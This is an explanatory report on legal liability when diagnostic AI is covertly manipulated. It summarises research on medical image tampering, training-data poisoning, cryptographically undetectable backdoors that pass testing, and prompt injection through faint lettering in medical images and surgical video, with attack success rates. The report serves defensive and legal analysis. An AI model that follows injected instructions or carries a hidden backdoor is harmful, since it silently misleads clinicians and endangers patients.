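# Who is responsible when a diagnostic AI is covertly manipulated: malpractice law, device regulation and hospital governance

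## The parties, the kinds of manipulation and the legal terms

Diagnostic AI is software that takes in medical data, such as a scan, and reports signs of disease. Usually a clinician sees its output and signs the diagnosis. Someone who secretly alters the software, or the data it reads, can make the output wrong without making it look unusual, and a patient may be harmed before anyone notices. Who pays for that harm is mainly a matter of tort law, which compensates people for injuries. Medical device regulation sets the security requirements for the software's maker. Hospital governance, meaning a hospital's own rules, purchasing and contracts, determines much of how the software is managed day to day.

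### One missed nodule

A hospital uses a tool that marks lung nodules on CT scans. A nodule is a small spot of tissue that is usually harmless but sometimes an early cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the tool for sale, and it carries the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements. The tool is software as a medical device, which means that it performs a medical purpose by itself and regulators treat it as a device. A patient with an 8 mm nodule is scanned. Because of a manipulation, the tool reports no finding, and the radiologist signs a normal report. Fourteen months later, doctors find cancer, now at a more advanced stage.

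The manipulation could have happened in at least four ways:

- Variant A, the altered scan: an intruder gets into the hospital's image archive and erases the nodule before the tool or the radiologist opens the scan.
- Variant B, the poisoned training data: before the manufacturer sells the tool, someone plants corrupted examples in the data it learns from, and the finished tool overlooks nodules like this one.
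- Variant C, the unpatched flaw: an attacker reaches the tool through a known security flaw that nobody patched, either because the manufacturer issued no fix or because the hospital never installed it.
- Variant D, the paid vendor: a company that gains from fewer findings pays the manufacturer to skew the output, and the manufacturer does so.

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) have already carried out variant A as a test. In *CT-GAN*, they used a generative model to add lung cancers to CT scans or remove them, and in a covert penetration test they intercepted and altered scans inside a working hospital's network. The motives they list range from insurance fraud and ransom to murder. A hospital's image archive is a central server that receives scans from the scanners, stores them and sends them to radiologists on request, so anyone who can alter a scan along that route controls what every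 later reader sees.

Variant C has a rough precedent in the courts. Stanford HAI's *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024) describes *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that a hospital had harmed them by failing to update the software on a surgical microscope. The case resembles Variant C only in the missing update, since it involved neither an attacker nor a diagnosis.

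### Kinds of manipulation

Much of the technical vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks partly by the stage at which the attacker acts.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in the training data so that the trained model makes errors. Some poisoning creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The NIST glossary gives the example of a square of white pixels added to an image. The model performs normally without the trigger, so a test on clean scans will probably miss the backdoor.

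*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario very close to variant B. An insider slips about 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million, and a radiology tool begins to miss early lung cancers, mostly in certain demographic groups. The errors look like familiar inequalities in care, and years pass before a retrospective review finds them. The insider needs only ordinary access, such as that of a radiology technician who contributes data. Abtahi and colleagues built the scenario from laboratory results and label it a projection, not a documented incident.

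Once the tool is in use, an attacker has to manipulate its inputs. An adversarial input is data altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gives the wrong answer. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the text or image a model reads, and the model follows them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) placed such instructions in images of confirmed cancers, some in lettering too faint or too small to be obvious to a person. All four of the 2024 models they attacked were susceptible. A general vision-language model used to detect nodules would be exposed to prompt injection, but a conventional nodule detector is not, because it takes no written instructions.

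Variant C doesn't correspond to any one of these techniques, because an unpatched flaw gives an attacker access but doesn't determine what the attacker does next. Variant D also fits the vocabulary awkwardly, because the manufacturer is entitled to change its own model and there is no intruder for a security team to find.

### Whether a reader could still see the nodule

Much of the law depends on whether the attacker changed the scan or fooled only the model. In variants B and D, and usually in C, the scan is intact, and anyone who looks at the right slice can see the nodule. In variant A, the attacker has removed the nodule from the image, so no reader could see it.

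An adversarial input alters the image, but it belongs with the cases where the nodule stays visible. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), changes invisible to the eye made the model misclassify many CT images of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient. An intruder in the archive who added only this kind of noise would therefore leave the radiologist with a readable scan. The legal position would be closer to variant B, even though the break-in would be the same as in variant A.

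Calling a nodule "visible" means only that a careful reader could have found it, and how many would have done so is a separate question. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that an expert may easily catch an attack by added noise, since the wrong output doesn't match what the image plainly shows. That is a reasonable expectation, but they offer it as background to an experiment on a different kind of attack, in which the radiologists judged whether mammograms were real and made no diagnoses. It also assumes that the radiologist reads the scan independently of the AI's output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against one's own evidence, makes that less likely.

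The harder attack, according to Zhou and colleagues, changes the diagnostic content of the image to deceive both the model and the human. The lung experiment by Mirsky and colleagues supports this, though it tested only three radiologists. The radiologists, who did not know about the tampering, nearly always judged scans with erased cancers to be healthy, as did a prize-winning screening model. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, which was some noise where a cancer had been removed. In practice, a radiologist may also have the patient's earlier scans and notes, which can expose an image swapped for an entirely different one. They would help less if a single nodule had been erased, particularly a new one, which would not appear on the earlier scans either.

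Erasure also complicates any complaint about the tool. In variant A, the tool read its input correctly, because it reported no nodule on an image that contained none. In variant B, the nodule was in the image and the tool failed to report it.

The difference also affects what the patient can prove. Fourteen months later, the patient's expert can open the stored scan in variant B and point to the nodule. In variant A the stored scan looks clean, and unless an untouched copy survives, the patient may struggle to show that there was anything to miss. Mirsky and colleagues thought the best way to detect tampering was a digital signature, which the scanner attaches to each scan and which no longer matches if someone alters the image. They had not seen an archive that used signatures, although the standard file format for medical images already allowed for them in 2019. In *Law and Adversarial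 Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) similarly complained that developers do not build the models themselves with later investigation in mind. A patient could quite possibly sue without ever learning which variant occurred.

### The parties

The patient bears the loss and usually knows least about its cause. The radiologist signed the report and may be a hospital employee or, as is common in the United States, an independent contractor. The hospital chose the tool, connected it to its network and runs the archive. The EU's AI Act calls the hospital a deployer, meaning a person or body that uses an AI system under its authority. The manufacturer designed and trained the tool and put it on the market.

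Behind the manufacturer there is often a component supplier, who may have provided a pre-trained model, a software library or the training scans. Siva Kumar and colleagues gave an early example of how this complicates liability, in which a drone maker takes a model published by academics, converts it to a different software framework and runs it on a commercial cloud service. If an attacker tricks the drone and it injures someone, they wrote, nobody yet knows how a court would divide the blame among the contributors. A nodule detector can also combine components from several sources, and one poisoned component can end up in many hospitals. Abtahi and colleagues project that a compromised medical foundation model, a general model that other firms build on, would reach 50 to 200 institutions. Their projection rests partly on analogy with SolarWinds, an attack that spread through ordinary business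 software.

The attacker is the most blameworthy party but usually the least useful one to sue. According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, US federal computer crime law plausibly covers several of these attacks. That law also allows victims to sue, but it is hard to find the attacker and then to recover any money. *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* (Robertson, 1992) attributes the large number of suits against people who merely set the stage for a crime to the fact that the criminals themselves are usually "judgment proof", meaning uninsured and without means.

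Computer crime is harder to prosecute because attackers can be distant and anonymous. The World Economic Forum's *Fighting cybercrime* (2019) cited an estimate that a US cyberattack had a 0.05% chance of being successfully investigated and prosecuted, compared with 46% for violent crime. The figure is old and rough, but TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* still describes the enforcement record as thin, in a year when the FBI logged over a million complaints. Even when prosecutors can name a suspect, they may be unable to arrest them. The Justice Department's *North Korean Government Hacker Charged* announced an indictment in July 2024 over ransomware attacks on US hospitals, but TechRadar's *US government launches appeal to take down one of the most notorious...* reported that the accused remained at large in North Korea.

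Insiders and the companies in variant D are easier to find than other attackers. A hospital may well identify an insider, but that person probably couldn't pay a cancer claim. The companies in variant D have addresses and assets, so it is the only variant where suing the people behind the manipulation is realistic.

### The legal terms

Regulators decide before sale whether a manufacturer may market the tool, and afterwards they can demand fixes or withdraw it, but they don't compensate injured patients. Courts decide after the harm whether someone owes the patient money. In court, a breach of a security rule can help the patient prove a case, but in the US, preemption (the displacement of state-law claims by federal regulation) can bar the claim entirely.

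The basic claim is negligence. In the United States, the patient has to prove four things, each as more likely than not: the defendant owed the patient a duty of care, the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused the harm, and there was real damage. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a competent professional in the circumstances. The damage here is the worse stage of the cancer and its consequences. Causation is difficult to prove in the nodule case because the patient must show both that a proper report would have led to earlier treatment and that earlier treatment would have made a difference. Fault-based claims in Europe raise broadly similar questions, with national variations.

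Malpractice is negligence in medical care, and in the US malpractice claims often have their own procedural rules. A negligence claim involving software does not always count as malpractice. In *Ambrose*, according to Stanford HAI, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence because the microscope's software managed administrative functions.

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer can be liable even if it took every possible precaution. The patient has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury. US courts distinguish defects in design, manufacture and warnings.

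Two further rules determine who may have to compensate the patient. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for its staff's negligence, so a hospital may have to pay for an employed radiologist's mistake even if it made none itself. The rule does not apply in its simple form to independent contractors. Joint and several liability lets the injured person collect the whole loss from any one liable party. That party must then try to recover a share from the others, and may get very little if one of them is an attacker who has vanished.

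The attacker's crime may also count as a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. US judges once treated almost any intervening crime this way, but the modern test is whether the crime was foreseeable. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a model jury instruction, defendants escape liability if they prove that a third party committed a crime or intentional wrong after their own conduct, and that they neither knew nor could reasonably have foreseen that someone would be likely to take advantage of the situation in this way. The instruction draws on the second edition of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, under which a crime does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The third edition, which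 Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. It drops the word "superseding", but according to a torts text on Open Casebook, it leads to much the same conclusions.

The California wording requires the crime to come after the defendant's conduct. In all four variants the attacker had finished before the radiologist opened the scan, so the attack cannot supersede anything the radiologist did. Only parties whose alleged lapse came before the attack can invoke the doctrine, such as a hospital accused of leaving its archive exposed or a manufacturer accused of leaving a flaw in place.

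The test also does not suit every claim. In *Collins v. Navistar*, someone had thrown a lump of concrete at a truck, and the truck's windshield was alleged to be defectively designed. A California appeal court held that the jury should not have applied the foresight test to the design claim, partly because the thrower had not been taking advantage of the defect. A hacker who exploits a flaw in a diagnostic tool is taking advantage of a defect, so there is some doubt about how far *Collins* would apply.

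## Experiments on manipulated models and the clinicians who read them

Courts judge clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers largely by what a reasonable party in their position could have noticed, so liability depends heavily on what "undetectable" means. Security researchers sometimes use the word to mean that a person looking at the image sees nothing wrong, sometimes that the usual software tests find nothing, and occasionally that someone has proved mathematically that no practical test could. A manipulation can be undetectable in one sense but not another. For example, an erased nodule may fool every radiologist who opens the scan, but if the scanner had digitally signed the file, a computer could detect the change at once.

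### Poisoned models that pass their tests

Attacks on medical AI drew wide attention in 2019, when Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that American healthcare gives many participants a financial reason to fool such models. They were writing about adversarial inputs, which don't change the model, but several later experiments have corrupted the model itself.

In 2025, Alber and colleagues published one such experiment in *Nature Medicine*. They planted medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training data for medical language models, which learn from text and produce written answers. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to adversarial prompts then rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. The unchanged scores are more worrying than the modest rise, because a benchmark score is an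 average over many questions and a fault confined to a few topics barely changes it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review from October 2026, cites the same experiment and treats it as an example of a general problem, which is that standard tests do not distinguish a poisoned model from a sound one.

An attacker may not need the training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, the numbers set during training. The model performed as well as before on other tasks. In principle, an intruder who reached the finished tool through an unpatched flaw, as in variant C, could do the same.

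Manipulation may still leave traces. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned data in fine-tuning, the extra training that fits a model to a particular job, hardly lowered scores on medical benchmarks but noticeably shifted the model's weights. A manufacturer could look for such shifts, but a hospital that uses the tool over the internet couldn't, because it never holds the weights.

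Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checked the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical facts and the relations between them. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers. Of the answers it flagged, 81.3% were harmful and the rest were false alarms. The share of false alarms would rise wherever harmful answers were rarer than in the test. The method suits written claims better than images, because no database of medical facts can confirm whether a particular CT slice contains a nodule.

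Abtahi and colleagues hold that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise an image model, however large its training set. They ran no experiments and took the range from earlier security research. For image models, their summary of that research lists laboratory benchmarks: versions of CIFAR and ImageNet, which are collections of everyday photographs, and some medical datasets. The success rates of 70% to 95% count only images that carry the attacker's trigger. This is decent evidence that a few hundred samples can plant a backdoor in a laboratory model, but weaker evidence about variant B, where the tool has to overlook ordinary nodules on scans without a trigger.

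Abtahi and colleagues seem aware of the gap between the two. They grade their confidence in each of their eight attack scenarios and give none the top grade. They also estimate that a backdoored system would run unnoticed for 6 to 24 months, a range that includes the 14 months in the nodule case, but they present this estimate as expert judgement.

### A proof that some backdoors cannot be found

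The strongest claim is that no practical test could reveal the manipulation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise for a client who pays an outside firm to train a model and wants to check the result. An honest firm runs a standard training procedure and delivers a classifier *h*, which labels each input *x* as +1 or −1 (for the lung tool, "nodule" or "no nodule"). A dishonest firm runs a different procedure that produces a classifier *g* and a secret key, then delivers *g* and keeps the key. With the key, it can take any input *x* and quickly compute a slightly altered input *x′* such that *g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell *g* from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, the usual stand-in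 in cryptography for "feasible in practice".

Goldwasser and colleagues proved different results depending on what the client may examine. In the black-box case, the client can run the model on any input but can't look inside it. A dishonest firm can then put a backdoor into any model, and nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree. The proof relies on the existence of secure digital signatures, as does everyday internet security. The small change to the input that triggers the backdoor works roughly like a signature that only the key's owner can produce, so someone who has collected triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

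In the white-box case, where the client has everything, including the weights and the training data, the proof covers only some simple models. These are networks with a single hidden layer and models that use random Fourier features, a method in which randomly chosen functions transform the data before a simple classifier sorts it. The dishonest firm uses the correct data and algorithm, and cheats only in the random numbers that start the process. To detect this, a client would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For random Fourier features, that problem is Continuous Learning With Errors, whose difficulty follows from that of well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the single-layer networks, the problem is finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

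This theorem would be of limited use to a lawyer in the nodule case. A modern nodule detector is very probably a deep network, so only the black-box result applies, and an expert with access to the weights might still find the backdoor. The theorem also concerns a dishonest trainer, and Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would leave statistical traces that existing defences can detect. The result therefore fits a dishonest supplier of pre-trained models much better than it fits the insider in variant B.

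The theorem is also limited to backdoors activated by a trigger in the input. On unaltered inputs, the backdoored model must by definition be about as accurate as an honest one. If the tool misses ordinary nodules often enough to matter, the theorem doesn't rule out detection, because a large enough test on scans with known nodules would show the drop in accuracy. The same is true of variant D if the manufacturer skews results on ordinary scans. To harm the nodule patient with a provably undetectable backdoor, the attacker would need to have both trained the model and tampered with the scan.

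Within those limits, Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept the risk of a backdoor. The problem extends to certificates of robustness, which guarantee that small changes to an input won't change the answer. Their method can produce a model that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a slightly altered version that the model gets wrong.

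They therefore looked at ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The firm could prove that it ran the training honestly, including its choice of random numbers, but this takes far more computation than the training alone and only works when the client already knows how to train the model and only needs to rent computing power. The client could train the delivered model a little further, but the signature-based backdoor can survive that. The client could also add random noise to every input to mask the trigger, which works if the client knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. An attacker who knows about the noise can make larger alterations, and adding enough noise to mask them may leave the tool useless on clean scans.

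### Hidden instructions in medical images

Prompt injection is much cruder and needs no access to the model. Clusmann and colleagues took images of six types from 18 patients with obvious, confirmed cancers and asked each model to describe them. GPT-4o missed the lesion 22% of the time without an injected instruction and 89% of the time with one. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did best under attack, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. Faint or tiny lettering worked about as well as plain lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective against the two Claude models.

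Even without an attack, the models missed between 17% and 41% of conspicuous cancers, which would make a tool with such rates a poor purchase. However, these were general-purpose models given single images, so the rates may not apply to specialised nodule detectors.

Clusmann and colleagues tried instructing the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of each model check the first one's answer. Neither method worked for three of the four models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. Every image in the experiment contained a cancer, so it did not test whether the more cautious model would also report lesions in healthy patients.

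Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) report similar results in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They put misleading text into 100 short clips of surgery and endoscopy and asked four models to perform tasks such as spotting bleeding, polyps or a forgotten sponge. When the text stayed on screen throughout, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model, and from 65% to 24% for GPT-o4-mini-high. In a smaller test on ten clips with visible bleeding, they made the text look like device information a surgeon would expect to see on the monitor. GPT-o4-mini-high's accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 93%, a difference that means little with only ten clips.

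The models were also asked to write out their reasoning about the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. The false text corrupted these observations as well as the verdict, so a surgeon who checked one against the other would often have found that they agreed. Writing out the reasoning made GPT-o4-mini-high more vulnerable and Qwen 2.5-VL less so. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes flagged a watermark in the video as inconsistent, which is almost the only case in these experiments of a model alerting its user.

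Success rates can be even higher when models give written advice. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models, in which injections succeeded 94.4% of the time. Some of the resulting recommendations were for drugs such as thalidomide during pregnancy.

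The models in all these tests are older than the best ones on sale in December 2026. Newer models may well resist manipulation better, but these experiments can't establish that. The weakness appears in more than one specialty. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) lists related findings in skin imaging and in pathology, where the misleading text was in the images by accident. This makes sabotage harder for a patient to prove, because stray lettering could produce the same error.

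None of these experiments measures how likely an attack is. The researchers gave themselves access to the image or the conversation. A real attacker has to gain that access, and the difficulty depends on the hospital's network and on how the hospital sends data to the company that runs the model. Unusually, Mirsky and colleagues also tested gaining access, in one hospital.

### Radiologists looking at altered images

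Mirsky and colleagues ran their lung experiment in two stages. In the first, the three radiologists read 80 scans blind. According to the paper's introduction, they called 94% of the patients whose cancers had been erased from the scans healthy, but the paper's patient-by-patient results work out at 90%. The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to identify the fakes among 20 more scans.

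The warning helped somewhat with tumours that the researchers had added, but very little with tumours they had erased. The paper gives two figures for the share of removals that still succeeded, 87% and 90%, and its detailed tally is more discouraging than either. The radiologists recognised the removal in 2 of their 30 judgements about spots where a nodule had been erased, and also reported a removal at 5 of 23 spots where nothing had happened. So in variant A, a radiologist who had read about this kind of attack would have been little more likely to notice it than one who hadn't.

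Cruder tampering is easier to detect. When software pasted ready-made tumours into scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also wrongly rejected three of the ten genuine scans.

Zhou and colleagues used a generative model to add cancers to mammograms or remove them. The altered images changed their diagnostic model's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had originally got right, including 42 of the 44 in which a cancer had been removed. They then asked five breast imaging specialists to judge whether each of 436 mammograms, half of them altered, was real. Afterwards the specialists studied 100 pairs of real and altered images side by side and repeated the test with new images.

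| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images caught, before training | Altered images caught, after | Real images not accepted as real, before | Real images not accepted as real, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 6% | 15% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 35% | 51% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | under 1% | 3% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 6% | 5% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 39% | 35% |

Experience doesn't explain which readers did well. Training helped two readers and made the least experienced one worse. After training, Reader 2 caught more fakes but also rejected about half of the real mammograms.

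Zhou and colleagues' view that hospitals could tolerate some false alarms seems optimistic, because tampering must be rare. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, Reader 4, the best of the five, would have a 71% chance of catching it but would also reject about 600 genuine images. No breast clinic could work like that, and a reader who knew the odds would sensibly stop reporting suspicions. This problem did not arise in the experiment because half of the images were fake.

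It also left out information that might help a radiologist in practice. The readers had no earlier mammograms or clinical notes, and they saw images at reduced resolution. Two of them also took the test at an even lower resolution. Both told real from altered images more accurately overall, but one caught more of the altered images and the other caught fewer, so it isn't clear that higher resolution would help.

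Image generators have improved a good deal since then. Iversen (2026), in *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*, describes a study that Mickael Tordjman and colleagues published in *Radiology* in March 2026. Seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. Before anyone mentioned fakes, only 41% of the radiologists noticed that some of the images were artificial. Once they knew, their average accuracy in telling real from synthetic was 75%. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* adds that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI helped them spot the fakes, and that they diagnosed synthetic X-rays about as accurately as real ones, at around 92%.

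These X-rays, however, were entirely synthetic, not edited images of real patients. AuntMinnie's *Can you spot a ‘deepfake’ x-ray?* reports that ChatGPT generated one set and RoentGen, an open-source model, generated the other. Tordjman told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that likely uses of such fakes include false insurance claims and litigation. The experiment is closer to a fake fracture in a lawsuit than to a single nodule removed from a real scan.

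### Software that looks for tampering

Software might do this reliably even if radiologists can't, but general-purpose models vary widely in accuracy, and some do little better than chance. In the same *Radiology* study, GPT-4o judged 85% of images correctly, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, according to JUCM.

A specialised detector did better, according to its maker. AI or Not (2026), a company that sells such software, announced that its product had caught all the synthetic X-rays in a set that Tordjman and colleagues had released, with 95% overall accuracy. If half of the set was genuine, the product must have flagged about one in ten genuine X-rays as synthetic, which is too many for routine use, as explained above. The test also covered only fully synthetic images, not small edits to real ones.

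Digital signatures avoid the trade-off, because a signature either matches the file or it doesn't. In its press release on the study, the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) recommends attaching signatures automatically when the image is captured and linking them to the technologist, along with embedding watermarks in the image. Mirsky and colleagues also favoured signatures, which would expose variant A and any adversarial noise added in the archive. Signatures would not detect a poisoned or deliberately skewed tool, because the scan itself would be authentic.

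Abtahi and colleagues propose guarding against a corrupted tool by running several different models side by side, including older versions of the same one, and having clinicians review cases where the models disagree. In variant B, a rival product trained on different data might well have marked the nodule. The idea is sensible, but they describe the scheme as unvalidated and haven't assessed its cost. Different models also disagree when none has been corrupted, so whether a hospital could use the scheme would depend on the false alarm rate.

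### Wrong advice about an intact scan

In variants B and D, the radiologist has a readable scan and a tool that reports nothing. Experiments on automation bias closely resemble this situation even when they involve no attacker, because the researchers knowingly give the reader wrong advice, and the error looks the same to the reader whoever planted it.

The clearest figures come from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. The researchers made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the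 very experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

So even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong, on images they could read well without help. The percentages may not carry over to a hospital. The product was imaginary, and 12 errors in 40 is presumably far more than a radiologist would meet in a working tool. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the readers' error rate, because frequent errors might have made them suspicious. Dratsch and colleagues also gave readers a wrong rating, whereas the nodule tool gives no alert. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between errors of commission, where the clinician follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. The nodule case involves an error of omission, and the two kinds may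 not occur at the same rate.

Other studies have similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct advice helped a great deal and wrong advice lowered accuracy below what the professionals achieved alone. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that less experienced physicians benefited from a model's suggestions but specialists did not, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

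Two obvious remedies, having the tool explain its output and training clinicians in AI literacy, have not stopped wrong advice from misleading clinicians. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians became less accurate on written cases when a systematically biased model advised them, and visual explanations of the model's output did not remove the effect. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a randomised trial of automation bias in physicians trained in AI literacy. *The unintended negative consequences* summarises what appears to be the same trial and reports that the physicians still showed significant bias when the language model was wrong.

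Source references can make physicians more likely to abandon a correct answer when an AI system is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone and then again with an AI system that cited its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the system. In 48 cases, however, the physician had been right and the system was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the citations seemed to support the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

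The system in that study made its errors without any tampering. The researchers also didn't assign convincing citations at random, so the cases that had them may have been harder in other ways. Still, an attacker who controls such a system's output could presumably supply plausible citations too.

A trial in lung pathology looks far more reassuring. Pathologists reviewed cases with and without help from a model called PulmoFoundation, and *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that wrong AI output led them into an error in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. This is compatible with the results of Dratsch and colleagues, who measured what happened when the advice was wrong. The pathology trial counted harm across all observations, and the model was presumably right in most of them. Its 0.2% figure is the more useful one for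 a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool that hasn't been manipulated, but when a manipulated tool gives deliberately wrong advice about a patient's scan, what matters is how often radiologists resist wrong advice.

Hospitals could require radiologists to read the scan before they open the AI result. That should help, since a radiologist who has already found the nodule would have to change their mind to dismiss it, but physicians do sometimes abandon a correct answer. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians recorded their own answer before they saw the system's. They were right and the system was wrong in 48 cases, and in 17 of those they gave up the correct answer.

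## Malpractice law and the clinician who relied on the output

A physician who abandons a correct diagnosis because an AI tool suggested a wrong one has made a mistake, but it is malpractice only if the physician's conduct fell below the standard of care. There is little case law on how the use of an AI tool affects that judgment. Stanford HAI searched 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software of any kind, many of them outside medicine. Lawyers therefore mostly reason from general malpractice law.

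### Following or overriding the tool

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, set out eight scenarios. An AI recommends either the usual treatment or an unusual one, the recommendation is right or wrong for the patient, and the physician follows or rejects it. In four of the eight the patient gets the right treatment, so there is no injury and no claim. The other four are:

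| The AI recommends | Right for this patient? | The physician | Likely result in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | Yes | Rejects it | Liable |
| Usual care | No | Follows it | Not liable |
| Unusual care | Yes | Rejects it | Not liable |
| Unusual care | No | Follows it | Liable |

A physician is liable only if they departed from usual care, whatever the AI recommended. Price and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, concluded that using medical AI as "a confirmatory tool" carries the least liability risk.

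Manipulation adds a further condition, the reason the AI was wrong. This alone does not change the table, since a sabotaged recommendation and an unintentional error have the same consequences for the physician. But the kind of manipulation determines which row a case belongs in.

The scheme needs some adjustment for diagnosis because it was built around treatment, where usual care is a particular drug or dose. In diagnosis, usual care means examining the scan competently and reporting what is there. If the scan is intact and a competent radiologist would have reported the nodule, a tool that reports nothing is in effect recommending a departure from usual care. A radiologist who follows it falls in the last row and is liable. If an intruder has erased the nodule from the scan, a competent radiologist would report nothing either. The tool's output then agrees with usual care but is still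 wrong, so the radiologist falls in the second row and is not liable.

Manipulation can also lead a physician to override the tool when it is right. Someone could sabotage a tool so that it raised constant false alarms, and radiologists who had learned to dismiss its alerts might then dismiss a correct one. If the scan had not been altered and the nodule was visible, dismissing the alert would depart from usual care, and the physician would probably be liable.

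### Who decides what counts as competent

All of this assumes that a court knows what usual care is and defers to it. US courts traditionally did defer, treating physicians' customary practice as the legal standard. Most other defendants have never had this privilege. A business can follow the custom of its trade and still be negligent because, as Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1932, a whole trade may lag behind in adopting new devices.

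Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, traces how far states have moved away from custom. Some have moved little. In a 2017 Wisconsin case, the court accepted that customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". But by 2000, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected custom as the test, and nine more had adopted a "reasonable physician" standard, under which the jury considers what a reasonable physician would have done, even if most physicians do something else. Peters concedes that the states' language is too confused for a precise count. He adds that many of the remaining courts let experts testify that care was "acceptable" without any evidence of what is customary. Peters advised the drafters of the new standard described below and strongly supports it, which gives him a reason to see the law as already moving that way.

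The American Law Institute, the private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes the Restatements, approved a new malpractice standard in 2024. Section 5 requires the care, skill and knowledge that similar providers in similar circumstances would regard as competent. Prevailing practice is still relevant, and the comments Peters quotes describe it as "usually" competent, but a jury may find that a common practice falls short of what the profession itself considers competent. The restatement does not bind a state's courts until that state adopts it. According to the abstract of *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025), many courts will continue to rely heavily on prevailing practice for now.

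The choice of standard could decide the nodule case. Suppose busy radiologists customarily skim any scan in which the tool finds nothing. In a state that strictly follows custom, the radiologist would have met the standard of care by skimming. Under section 5, however, the patient could call an expert to testify that radiologists know skimming is unsafe but do it anyway because of their workload.

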